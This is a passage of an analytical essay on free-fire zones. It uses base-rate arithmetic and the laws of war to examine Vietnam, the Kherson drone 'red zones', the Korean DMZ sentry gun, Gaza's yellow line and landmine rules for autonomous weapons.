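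Bombardment drove out large numbers of people. *The War in Numbers* describes guerrilla-controlled areas from which almost the whole population had fled, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. Those who remained were probably the people least able to move, and an army that took their presence as a sign of loyalty to the enemy misunderstood why they were there.

### How empty a zone has to be

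A commander can conclude that most of the people left in the zone are fighters only if the evacuation is almost complete, because civilians far outnumbered fighters to begin with. Statisticians call the starting proportion of fighters the base rate.

Suppose that an area contains 10,000 villagers and 200 fighters, and that none of the fighters leave.

| Villagers who leave | Villagers still there | Fighters still there | Fighters as a share of those present |
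|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 98% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 99.8% | 20 | 200 | 91% |

If a zone held 10,000 villagers and 200 fighters, evacuating 90% of the villagers would be very difficult, yet anyone firing at random afterwards would still hit about five villagers for every fighter. For fighters to make up 90% of the people present, about 99.8% of the villagers would have to leave, with only about 22 remaining.

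The example favors the commander by assuming that all the fighters stay. Guerrillas can also read the leaflets, and they are usually younger and fitter than the people they live among. If half the fighters leave along with 90% of the villagers, the fighters' share is only 9%. If fighters and villagers leave at the same rate, the share stays at 2% however many people go, and the commander has learned nothing about those who remain. Even a nearly perfect evacuation doesn't last. If 200 villagers slip back into the zone in the last row to bring in the harvest, the fighters' share falls from 91% to 48%.

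Wartime figures also suggest that most people in guerrilla-held hamlets did not belong to the communist forces. According to *The War in Numbers*, about 2.8 million people lived in hamlets that the Americans rated as wholly under guerrilla control in January 1967. Later that year, intelligence analysts were arguing over the total strength of the communist forces in South Vietnam. Even the lowest estimates they could justify were heading for well over 400,000, including part-time village militias and party officials. Even if all of these people had lived in the guerrilla-held hamlets, they would have made up only about one in seven or eight inhabitants. The real share was lower because many were North Vietnamese troops in jungle camps or lived elsewhere.

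Recognition can distinguish fighters from the villagers who remain, which evacuation cannot do. In the zone that 90% of the villagers have left, one person in six is a fighter. Suppose a soldier can see whether somebody is carrying a rifle, and that half the fighters carry one but only one villager in a hundred does. The people with rifles will then include about 100 fighters and 10 villagers, so 91% of them are fighters. Without that sign, reaching 91% would require evacuating another 980 villagers. Running from a helicopter is a much less useful sign. If 80% of fighters and 40% of frightened villagers run, only 29% of the people running are fighters, and a crew that shoots at them will still kill mostly villagers.

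### Lewy's estimate of the civilian dead

Nobody knows how many of the people American forces counted as enemy dead were civilians. The best-known estimate, about a third, comes from the political scientist Guenter Lewy in *America in Vietnam* (1978). Lewy wrote the book partly to defend American conduct against the charge that the war was criminal, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate.

Lewy started from the Defense Department's figure of about 950,000 communist forces killed between 1965 and 1974. Officials believed this figure should be cut by 30% to allow for exaggeration, which leaves about 666,000. Lewy then assumed that a third of these, about 222,000, were civilians and the other 444,000 were fighters. The one-third share is a judgement, because no army had examined the bodies and separated civilians from fighters.

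*The War in Numbers* does not discuss Lewy but gives a reason to doubt his total of 444,000 dead fighters. It accepts that the body count was full of false reports and quotes generals who called it worthless. But it points out that American and South Vietnamese troops never saw most of the communist dead. Artillery and bombs killed people in places that nobody inspected, disease killed others, and retreating units carried bodies away. These uncounted deaths may have equaled or even outnumbered the falsely reported ones. Vietnam's government puts its side's military losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. Those figures are rough, but they are far above Lewy's total.

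This objection does little to weaken Lewy's one-third figure. If many fighters died uncounted, the total number of fighters killed rises, but the proportion of civilians among the bodies that troops counted stays the same.

Other critics think Lewy put the civilian toll too low. Nick Turse, who used Army files on alleged war crimes for *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013), finds a figure of about two million civilian dead plausible, whereas Lewy's total for all causes is below 600,000. One operation suggests that civilians could sometimes make up more than a third of the reported enemy dead. In Speedy Express, which began in the Mekong Delta in late 1968, an American division reported killing nearly 11,000 of the enemy but captured only about 750 weapons. Common Dreams' *The Pentagon Book Club* (2010) recounts that US advisers complained in 1969 that the division was raising its count by killing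 civilians from helicopters. An American official later told *Newsweek* that as many as 5,000 of the dead were noncombatants, which would be almost half. The Army said that many guerrillas died at night or under air attack, where troops could not collect their weapons, and that some had never carried any. This may explain part of the gap, but it hardly explains a ratio of about fifteen bodies to each weapon.

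A third is therefore best read as a plausible middle estimate for the war as a whole. It is weak evidence about strike zones, where much of the fire was unobserved and the dead, civilian or not, often went uncounted.

### The law since 1977

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the treaty that now deals most directly with free-fire zones. States adopted it in 1977, two years after the Vietnam War ended. Three of its articles rule out the reasoning behind such zones.

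Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status. Under the same article, a civilian population remains civilian even if some fighters live in it. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, and violence or threats whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

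Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Under its final paragraph, nothing in the article authorises an attack on civilians. The warning is an extra duty on the attacker, and civilians who ignore it are still civilians.

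Simons makes the same two objections to the American doctrine. It rested on the presumption that an army could lawfully attack anyone who stayed after a warning, and it substituted the warning for distinguishing civilians from combatants. The laws of war already banned attacks on civilians in the 1960s, although the treaties of the time contained much less about doubt and precautions.

How much doubt triggers the presumption is still disputed. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. How much danger soldiers should accept to protect civilians is a separate moral dispute. The United States has never ratified the protocol and for years denied that customary law contained this presumption,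 but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information shows otherwise.

The duty to verify requires an attacker to check the particular target as far as is feasible. Even if 91% of the people in a nearly empty zone really were fighters, a commander's claim to have little doubt about any one of them would be hard to defend, because a percentage is no substitute for a check that somebody could have made. How much an attacker can check depends on the equipment. A gun crew firing over a ridge in 1967 could learn little about the people on the other side unless it sent an observer, while a drone pilot with a live picture can learn a great deal.

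### The red zones of Kherson

Russian forces captured Kherson in March 2022 and withdrew across the Dnipro river that November. They have since held the opposite bank, a few kilometres from the city. From mid-2024 they increasingly attacked with quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that can drop a grenade or a mine. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) gives the drones' typical range as 5 to 25 kilometres. Many are modified civilian models less than 40 centimetres across.

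At about the same time, Telegram channels linked to Russian military units began posting videos of the attacks, along with maps that marked parts of the city in red. One map covered about 45 square kilometres, according to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). A post in July 2024 said that civilians moved about in the red zone at their own risk and that "any movement is a target". Other posts declared all transport a legitimate target and advised people to go before the trees that residents used as cover lost their leaves. The Ukrainian group Truth Hounds found that the channels used "red zone" for a strip along the river that reached about 2.5 kilometres inland.

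Staying outside the red area did not make people safe. The Commission, three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, found that the attacks covered a larger area than the map showed. In June 2025 a channel announced that the strike zone would expand. The boundary was public, unlike most lines on military maps in Vietnam, but nobody could rely on it.

In October 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended its earlier findings to two more regions along the river.

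| Investigation | Evidence | Area examined | Civilian casualties from drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, June 2025 | 59 interviews, 83 videos from Russian channels | Two districts on Kherson's riverfront | 30 killed and 483 injured in the city, May to mid-December 2024 |
| UN Commission, May 2025 | 91 interviews, over 300 videos | Kherson and 16 other places along 100 km | 146 killed and 1,405 injured, June 2024 to 10 March 2025 |
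| UN Commission, October 2025 | 226 interviews, over 500 videos | Over 300 km in three regions | Over 200 killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024 |

Some of the October interviews were about Russian deportations of civilians from occupied territory rather than drones. The casualty figures all come from Ukrainian officials and differ mainly because they cover different places and periods.

The investigators' own evidence is more independent. They matched landmarks in the videos to maps and satellite images to locate each attack, and Human Rights Watch used shadows to estimate the time of day. The Commission geolocated 124 videos for its first report and 247 for its second, and traced and interviewed some of the people who appear in them. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately, and in eight cases could check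 a witness's account against footage from the drone.

Neither body shows what share of all Russian drone attacks in Kherson hit civilians. Ukrainian troops hold positions throughout the city, and Human Rights Watch did not study attacks on clearly military targets. In many videos, it could not tell whether civilians were using the vehicle or house that the drone struck. But a lawful attack on a gun position does not excuse an attack on a cyclist, so the findings don't depend on that share.

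Human Rights Watch sent its findings and questions to the Russian government in April 2025 and had received no answer when it completed its report. Russia does not recognise the Commission and by October had not replied to any of its 35 written requests. Russian officials have accused Ukraine of similar drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory. The Commission tried to check these claims but could not reach a conclusion, because it had no access to the area, feared for the safety of witnesses and got no response from Russia.

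As far as published records show, the red zone was never an official order either. Human Rights Watch could not confirm who ran the channels. The Commission found them closely tied to the drone units, because the videos could only have come from the drones' own feeds. It noted that the busiest channel, with more than 50,000 followers, was registered with the Russian state. It saw no sign that the authorities had tried to stop the attacks or the posts. In May it concluded that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. In October it added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, finding a coordinated policy to drive civilians out. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission confirms findings of its investigation following visit to Ukraine* (2025) reports that the Commission's members repeated these conclusions after visiting Ukraine in November.

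The finding of forcible transfer raises doubt about whether the red-zone posts were lawful warnings, which tell civilians about danger from an attack on a military target so that they can get away. Human Rights Watch argues that the posts do not qualify because they falsely imply that civilians who stay become legitimate targets. The Commission went further and treated the posts as part of a campaign to spread terror. American leaflets in Vietnam were meant to get civilians away from an attack on someone else, whereas the attacks along the Dnipro, according to the Commission, targeted civilians to make them leave.

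In Antonivka, a riverside suburb of Kherson, the population fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024, and most of those who left did so in the last two months. Those who stayed were mainly older people, people with limited mobility or no means of leaving, and people caring for relatives. Drone attacks had closed most of the shops by November and stopped the buses in much of the suburb, so residents had to travel further for food, often on foot or by bicycle and sometimes across the red zone.

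It is absurd to presume that anyone in such a place is hostile, because too few of the people there are fighters. With 2,300 residents still in Antonivka, Ukraine would have needed more than 20,000 soldiers there for nine in ten people to be fighters.

### What the drone pilots could see

On 28 September 2024, Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling from Antonivka towards the centre of Kherson when a drone took off from a roof and followed her for nearly 300 metres. She swerved, but it dropped a grenade beside her, wounding her in the neck, leg and ribs. A Russian channel posted footage of the attack the same day. The caption claimed that Ukrainian soldiers ride bicycles and that this one had been "accurately eliminated". Human Rights Watch verified a longer video that shows the drone tracking her for at least 13 seconds.

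The case is typical of the evidence. Most of the attacks the Commission examined happened in daylight, and the people in the videos were visibly civilian. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. Others struck ambulances, so crews arrived late or could not come at all, which made wounds more likely to be fatal.

In Vietnam, artillery crews and helicopter gunners often had no reliable way to tell who they were firing at, and the presumption that anyone in the zone was hostile was a bad substitute for recognition. In Kherson, the pilots had the information and time to judge who was below, and they could have flown on, but the red zone replaced that judgement. A pilot who watches a woman on a bicycle for 13 seconds and then drops a grenade has not mistaken her for something else, so "error rate" is not quite the right term for what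 happened.

A pilot could still use the zone to justify the attack, because if anything that moves is a target, it no longer matters what the camera shows. Whoever wrote the caption about Pavlenko also called her a soldier, which suggests that the zone alone was not always enough justification.

By 2025 some pilots were using their cameras to find occupied houses. Witnesses told the Commission that drones hovered over a street for long periods and attacked after the pilots saw signs of life. They said that often one drone broke through the roof and a second dropped an explosive through the hole. One woman had stopped hanging her washing outside because it would show that somebody lived there.

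## Closed borders: the Korean demilitarised zone and Gaza's yellow line

The red zone in Kherson covered streets where thousands of people lived. A rule that treats everyone inside a zone as an enemy is more plausible on a fortified border, where fences, mines and soldiers keep nearly everybody away. The demilitarised zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about as empty as a border zone gets. The 1953 armistice created this strip, about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, to keep the two armies apart. In the 2000s South Korea funded the development of a sentry gun to watch it.

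Gaza's yellow line, which Israeli forces have held since the ceasefire of October 2025, is also a military boundary that civilians must not cross. But it runs past tent camps and through ruined neighbourhoods, and more than two million people live on one side of it.

### What the SGR-A1 could detect

Samsung Techwin, a defence company in the Samsung group, developed the SGR-A1 gun with Korea University and built prototypes in 2006. It sits on a fixed post about as tall as a child and cost roughly $200,000. South Korea's conscripts guard the whole border around the clock, and The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* noted that falling birth rates would make conscripts scarcer.

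According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the sentry gun had three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. Together they could spot a person up to two miles (3.2 kilometres) away by day and one mile (1.6 kilometres) by night, although some accounts give a daytime range of 2.5 miles. The machine gun had a range of about 800 metres. Someone walking towards it over open ground would therefore be detectable for about 25 minutes by day, or eight by night, before coming within the gun's range. Hills and trees would often shorten that, but there would usually be some time to work out who was coming.

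According to Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, the SGR-A1's software distinguished people from animals and objects. It could not generally tell one kind of person from another. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, explains that sentry guns recognise targets mainly by heat and movement, which are much the same for a farmer and a commando. The one exception was that the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender.

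The gun also had a spoken challenge. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a machine that treated anyone entering the DMZ as an enemy by default and then tried to identify them by voice. If the person did not quickly give the right access code, the system could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a deadlier weapon. The Register, however, saw no sign in Samsung's material of any way to give a warning, while SIPRI reports that a human operator spoke to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment.

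A password can only identify friends. A South Korean patrol would know the code, but the challenge would not distinguish between a defector, a lost farmer and a North Korean commando, none of whom would know it. SIPRI notes the same limit in the radio systems that air defences use to tell friend from foe, which in practice can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly.

Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify every human in the DMZ as an enemy, and defends the choice. He argues that the zone contains no civilians because it is so heavily fortified, and that most North Korean refugees avoid it by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand. But he expects that an automatic gun would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross illegally pose no military threat.

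### Whether it could fire without a human

Engineers distinguish two ways of sharing control of such a gun. With a "human in the loop", the gun alerts an operator and waits for an order to shoot. With a "human on the loop", it selects a target and fires by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off.

Samsung Techwin always maintained that a person had to decide whether the SGR-A1 fired. It told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to use a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* adds that the person making the decision would sit in a remote bunker. Even Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, described the gun as firing only if a human gives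 the command.

Velez-Green believes that the robot could also work the second way. He cites a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human and not the robot should make the final decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers that the robot must have been able to make that decision. The inference is weak, because an engineer could say the same about a gun built without that ability. He also cites a report on the ethics of military robots that California Polytechnic State University prepared for the US Navy's research office. The report describes a fully automatic mode, but it was not a test of this robot. Velez-Green concedes that no outsider can be sure. He adds that after the bad publicity about killer robots, neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode.

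SIPRI's later account supports the company. It says the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander.

The denial is less conclusive than it seems, because the SGR-A1 already found and tracked its target before it needed permission to fire. According to TribLive, experts suggested that an operator could alter the robot to make its own decisions. Whether South Korea ever let it shoot unsupervised probably matters more than whether the robot ever had such a mode, and there is no public record of an SGR-A1 shooting anybody.

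DODAAM, a rival company, designed a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot people without help from an operator. SIPRI reports that prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM added a mode in which the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire, and said that all its customers used that mode. They reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which bought the gun to protect air bases and other sites where intruders should be rare. An army that mistakenly shoots one of its own mechanics on its own base suffers the loss itself, which may explain the buyers' caution.

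### Where South Korea used it

Sources disagree about the gun's deployment. The Register expected it on the border by the end of 2007. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), published on the military commentary site StrategyPage, reported that South Korea had halted its plans after a year-long test of sensors and armed robots, because the sensors missed refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Army Technology, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the army began another trial in 2010 at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several guns were reportedly in operation. Two years later SIPRI listed the model as retired and said it had never been placed in the DMZ, because the armistice forbids weapons there. SIPRI did find that the army had tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq.

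Much of this is consistent if the trial guns stood just outside the zone's southern boundary and faced into it. SIPRI's legal explanation is not enough by itself, because both Koreas have kept armed guard posts inside the zone for decades despite the armistice. The number of guns is secret. South Korea most likely tested the SGR-A1 for several years and never relied on it along most of the border.

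If StrategyPage is right about the first test, the sensors' failure to detect people did not endanger refugees, because the gun could not target anyone the sensors had missed. But an army that wants fewer missed detections may make its sensors more sensitive, which would also send more uncertain detections to the gun.

### Who still turns up in the DMZ

Velez-Green's claim that the DMZ has no civilians is almost true. The exception on the southern side is Daeseong-dong, a village with fewer than 200 residents, who live under a curfew and work their fields under military protection. If the army kept a sentry gun from pointing at their land, the gun would not have to recognise them. Restriction works well here because the villagers are few and their location is known.

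Other people arrive without notice. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the border fences and knocked on a South Korean barracks door to give himself up. In June 2024 groups of North Korean soldiers working in the zone strayed across its central line, apparently by accident, and went back after the South fired warning shots. In July 2025 a North Korean civilian crossed on foot. People have also crossed from the South. According to StrategyPage (2010), a South Korean fled north through the zone in 2009 to escape arrest.

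According to the same item, North Korea's last two armed incursions had taken place four years earlier. So for some years the people crossing were at least as likely to be defectors or fugitives as attackers. The calculation about evacuated villages in Vietnam applies to the DMZ too. A gun in an empty zone will seldom encounter anyone, but the emptiness is little guide to whether the next person it encounters will be hostile.

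Raised arms are a useful sign of surrender only if the person can raise them and knows that a gun is monitoring the area. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while his former comrades shot at him. They hit him about five times, and he collapsed against a low wall on the southern side, where South Korean soldiers crawled out to fetch him. He could not have held up his hands or given a code. Other defectors crawl through the undergrowth at night to hide from North Korean guards, much as an infiltrator would, and a soldier who means to surrender may carry his rifle until the last moment. To tell these people from attackers, a gun's software would have to interpret wounds, gunfire from behind and the way a person responds to a voice over several minutes, or else pass the case to a human.

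In July 2025, South Korean troops watched the civilian for most of a day, approached him after dark and led him out. A machine that gives people a short time to say a password would not allow any of this.

Operators can be this patient because the DMZ is so empty. If the guns seldom detect a real person, an operator can spend half an hour on each one and lose very little. Velez-Green objects that waves of attackers would overwhelm the operators, and that even a short wait for permission could let a sniper escape. That is a serious argument about an invasion, since Seoul is only about 35 miles from the border. But a commander would know that an invasion had begun and could change the rules then. The need to shoot quickly at a battalion doesn't justify doing the same to one man on foot in peacetime. Velez-Green also accepts that a supervisor with an off switch would probably use it only after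 the gun had shot the first innocent person.

### Gaza's old restricted strip

From 2007 the Israeli army installed remotely operated machine guns on the fence around Gaza. The fence faced farmland, and civilians were much more common there than in the Korean demilitarised zone. The system, called Sentry Tech, housed the guns in small armoured turrets several hundred metres apart. SIPRI reports that its sensors alerted an operator, who took control, could warn the person detected and decided whether to shoot. The machine had about the same role as Samsung described for the SGR-A1.

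Israel kept Palestinians out of a strip on their own side of the fence. In 2009 its aircraft dropped leaflets telling residents to stay at least 300 metres away, but soldiers often fired at people much further off. UN agencies estimated in 2010 that the restrictions affected about 17% of Gaza's land and 35% of its farmland. The width of the strip and the strictness of enforcement changed over the years, so farmers could not be certain how close they could safely go. Staying well back was safer but meant giving up part of the crop.

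The people in the strip bore the consequences of mistakes. In 2014 soldiers shot 15-year-old Attiya Nabaheen on his family's land near the fence, leaving him paralysed. In 2022 Israel's Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented him, as a resident of Gaza, from claiming compensation from the state.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence before its fighters broke through. They and other militants killed around 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages. The attack showed that a thin strip with guns behind it could not stop a large assault, and Israeli officials now justify much deeper buffer zones as protection against another.

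### Where the yellow line runs

Under the ceasefire that began on 10 October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a line inside Gaza that officials had coloured yellow on the map. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that the area on the Israeli side was up to 7 kilometres deep. It included most of Gaza's arable land, the high ground and every border crossing. Under the agreement, the line was temporary and Israeli troops were to withdraw further, but no date was set. In December 2025 the head of Israel's armed forces, Eyal Zamir, called the line "a new border line".

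The army marked the line with yellow concrete blocks and barrels, leaving gaps between them. In January some stretches still had no markers, and in other places the markers stood nearly half a kilometre deeper into Gaza than the agreed line. The Israeli military and the White House had published different maps, and according to Palestinians and mapping specialists the markers matched neither. Chris Osiek, an analyst who located blocks using social media videos, found at least four urban areas where they stood several hundred metres beyond the line on the military's map.

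Osiek's videos, satellite photographs and a resident's account make it hard to believe a military official's statement to AP that any deviations came to just a few metres. The photographs show that troops had demolished buildings up to about 300 metres outside the Israeli-held area in Tuffah, a neighbourhood of Gaza City. Ahmed Abu Jahal, who lives there, said the barrels were less than 100 metres from his house, although the military's map put the line about 500 metres away.

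Even a careful person could cross the yellow line by mistake. Fadel Naeem runs Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, which was receiving people shot near the line almost every day. On a visit to Khan Younis, he was looking for undamaged paths through the rubble and almost crossed the line before local people shouted at him to turn back.

The line also moved. In May, Farge's *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the military had often shifted the blocks further into the Palestinian side. By then, Israeli maps showed a wider restricted zone covering nearly two-thirds of Gaza. DW's *The dangers of living along Gaza's shifting front lines* (2026) describes a woman whose husband died trying to return to their home. That same week, The Guardian's *Netanyahu orders Israeli army to seize '70% of Gaza Strip'* (2026) reported plans to take more.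 In August, after the prime minister met American envoys, the army received orders not to enlarge the area it held, officially stopping the expansion, according to Israel National News' *The new directive IDF troops in Gaza received* (2026).

Meanwhile, the army was building a bank of earth. AP's *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (2026) used satellite images to trace more than 14 miles of it by July, some of which seemed to lie outside the yellow line. A bank is easier to see than scattered blocks, but few Palestinians appeared to know about it because they could not safely get close enough to see it.

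People who stay away from a fixed boundary will not cross it by accident. When the boundary moves, a family can end up in the forbidden area without leaving its tent. Moving again is hard where most people already live in crowded camps and depend on aid, and the line may later move past the next site too.

### Deaths near the line

Gaza's health ministry counted 447 Palestinians killed between the start of the ceasefire and mid-January 2026, AP reported. Israeli gunfire near the line had killed at least 77 of them, including 62 who had crossed the line, so about one in five had not crossed it. The ministry was part of Gaza's Hamas-run government, but UN agencies generally regard its records as reliable.

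The Israeli military had by then acknowledged killing 57 people around the line and said that most were militants. AP described some people killed who were not militants. Zaher Shamia, 17, was playing with his cousin and friends near the line in Jabaliya on 10 December when soldiers approaching with an armoured bulldozer opened fire, according to a witness. Two doctors confirmed that he had been shot and then run over by a bulldozer. A military official said that he knew Shamia was a civilian and that the military was looking into the death. Three days earlier a projectile had killed Ahed al-Bayouk, aged three, outside her family's tent near the southern coast, according to her mother, but the military denied killing the child.

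The UN human rights office verified 453 killings between the start of the truce and 5 February, about a third of them (152) near the line. Farge lists the 152 as 102 men, 15 women, 24 boys and 11 girls. The UN's number is about twice the ministry's, partly because the UN's count ends three weeks later and probably also because the ministry counted only deaths from gunfire.

These figures allow a rough test of the presumption that anyone near the line is an enemy. Women and children made up 50 of the 152 people killed. A few of the older boys may have been fighters, but even if every man was, the presumption would have been wrong for roughly a third of the dead. Some of the men were certainly civilians, so the real share must be higher. It was probably higher still among all those who approached the line, because the military says many civilians turn back when they hear warning shots, and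 a count of deaths leaves them out.

Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN office for the Palestinian territories, said the information raised serious concerns that soldiers were killing presumed civilians "simply on the basis of their proximity" to the line. If so, he said, the killings were unlawful and amounted to war crimes. This conditional finding concerns a pattern and does not establish how many of the 152 deaths fit it. It rests on the rule, described above for Vietnam and Kherson, that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

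### What soldiers said about their orders

AP (2026) interviewed soldiers in May about how they enforced the line, and also saw interview notes from Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans that collects soldiers' testimony. In one account, the instruction for anybody who crossed was to "eliminate him no matter what". Another soldier told AP that the order after the ceasefire was "If someone crosses the line, you shoot them". AP repeated in July that some soldiers had such orders and did not always know whom they were shooting at.

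The May report describes soldiers who called in coordinates on a hunch, or gave the last place where they had seen someone. This resembles the unobserved fire of Vietnam, but with a modern weapon. By the time the weapon lands, the person may have left, or someone else may be standing there. Nadav Weiman, who directs Breaking the Silence, said that distance from the target and some trigger-happy soldiers were part of the problem, but he mainly blamed the orders from above.

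Breaking the Silence opposes Israel's occupation, and readers who distrust it may discount its evidence. Officers who wanted the strict orders back are harder to discount, because they had little reason to invent those orders. *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line* (Green Shaulov, 2026) quotes an officer serving on the line who said his battalion commander used to tell troops that any adult who crossed it was subject to "shoot to kill". He said that in the weeks before the June report, a procedure for arresting suspects had replaced that order and allowed shots at the knees at most. A reserve officer called the change "the start of a slippery slope".

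The old order required soldiers to judge only whether a person was an adult, which is often difficult through a gunsight at several hundred metres. The arrest procedure requires much more of them, because they have to challenge people and see how they respond. A mistake is also more likely to leave someone wounded than dead. The procedure therefore lowers both the error rate and the severity in the harm formula, and it needs no new equipment.

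According to the officers, the commander of the Gaza Division said the change was a response to incidents that had drawn criticism. Troops had shot a Palestinian who used crutches and had killed two aid lorry drivers near the line. The military denied changing the rules of engagement and said it had clarified procedures after incidents it considered problematic. If the written rules never allowed soldiers to shoot every adult, headquarters might have seen the change as only a clarification, while troops who had been briefed differently would have seen it as a new rule.

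### Israel's account

The military says it fires on suspected militants who threaten its troops, and that soldiers must avoid harming uninvolved civilians as far as possible. An official told AP in January that when someone crosses, troops call out a warning and then fire warning shots, but he acknowledged that troops had killed some civilians.

The threat is real, though much smaller than during the war, so a soldier who sees a figure approaching in the dark cannot assume that it is a lost child. Militants killed five Israeli soldiers between the ceasefire and July 2026. The military said that somebody fired at troops operating near the line on 30 November but injured none of them (Israel National News, *Ceasefire violation*, 2026).

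Israel also blames Hamas. *COGAT's unusual warning to Gazans* (Kempinski, 2026) reports that COGAT, the Israeli agency for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, warned Gazans in August to keep away from the line and accused Hamas of deliberately pushing civilians towards it. Officers told Green Shaulov that Hamas may use some civilians to test how troops respond. If that is true, Hamas shares responsibility for the deaths. But the accusation also undermines the presumption of hostility, because an army that believes its enemy is sending civilians to the line has a particular reason to expect that the next person to cross will be a civilian. The officers acknowledged that people approached or crossed every day and that not all of them were terrorists.

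The military told AP in January that it was marking the line on the ground, and in July that it was working to mark the route clearly. Better markings would help people like Naeem, who was about to cross without knowing it. They would be less help to people who knowingly cross to reach a house or a field, and they would not address the killing of people who never crossed.

None of these reports attributes a death to a weapon that chose its own target. Soldiers fired rifles, called in strikes and drove the bulldozer in Jabaliya. In July the military told AP that it had created a "security zone" around the line with "intelligence and technological assets", but it gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell what the sensors detect or whether any of them aim a gun. An automatic gun programmed to shoot every adult who crossed would carry out the old order as the officers described it. The order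 would also be harder to relax informally, because there would be no soldier to notice that someone was on crutches and decide not to shoot.

Killings in Gaza continued into December 2026. *Israeli fire kills four in Gaza* (al-Mughrabi, 2026) reported deaths from strikes in Khan Younis on 1 December, soon after Israel approved a limited deployment of foreign peacekeepers. Two days later, Anadolu's *Palestinian killed as Israel renews attacks across Gaza in continued ceasefire violations* put the number killed since the truce at 1,735 or more. AP's figure in late July was just over 1,100, or about four deaths a day up to then and nearly five a day since. Most of the deaths up to July came from air and drone strikes across Gaza, and the newer totals do not separate deaths near the line. The arrest procedure may therefore have saved lives near the line without visibly changing the total, or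 soldiers may have kept shooting as before.

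## Rules that confine autonomous weapons by area, time and target

A landmine strikes whoever comes too close, without anyone deciding to fire, as an automatic gun on Gaza's yellow line would. Pressure, a pull on a wire or the nearness of a body sets it off, so it cannot tell a soldier from a child. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Because mines have almost no ability to distinguish targets, the rules for them mostly limit where an army may lay them and how long they may stay dangerous.

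### Fences, timers and the mine ban

The first such rules covered weapons at sea. In 1907 states agreed that a drifting contact mine had to become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it.

The main restrictions on landmines come from the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An army that lays long-lived anti-personnel mines must mark the perimeter of the mined area, protect it with a fence or something equivalent, and have soldiers watch it to keep civilians out. The markings must be durable and visible to a person about to enter. Before leaving, the army must clear the mines or hand the area to another state that agrees to maintain these protections.

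An army may leave its mines unfenced if they are designed to stop working. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, and up to ten could still explode after four months.

The fence rule makes the army that wants the mines pay much of the cost of safety, including the wire and the guards. But the rule has a large exception, because an army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear it if it cannot. Wars often leave minefields unattended this way. Villagers take the posts and wire, signs rust, and the maps disappear with the unit that drew them.

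Most states decided that fencing minefields and fitting mines with timers was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The ban does not cover mines designed to be set off by vehicles, or those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Old mines still kill people, and some armies still lay new ones. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count by anti-mine campaigners, recorded 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known.

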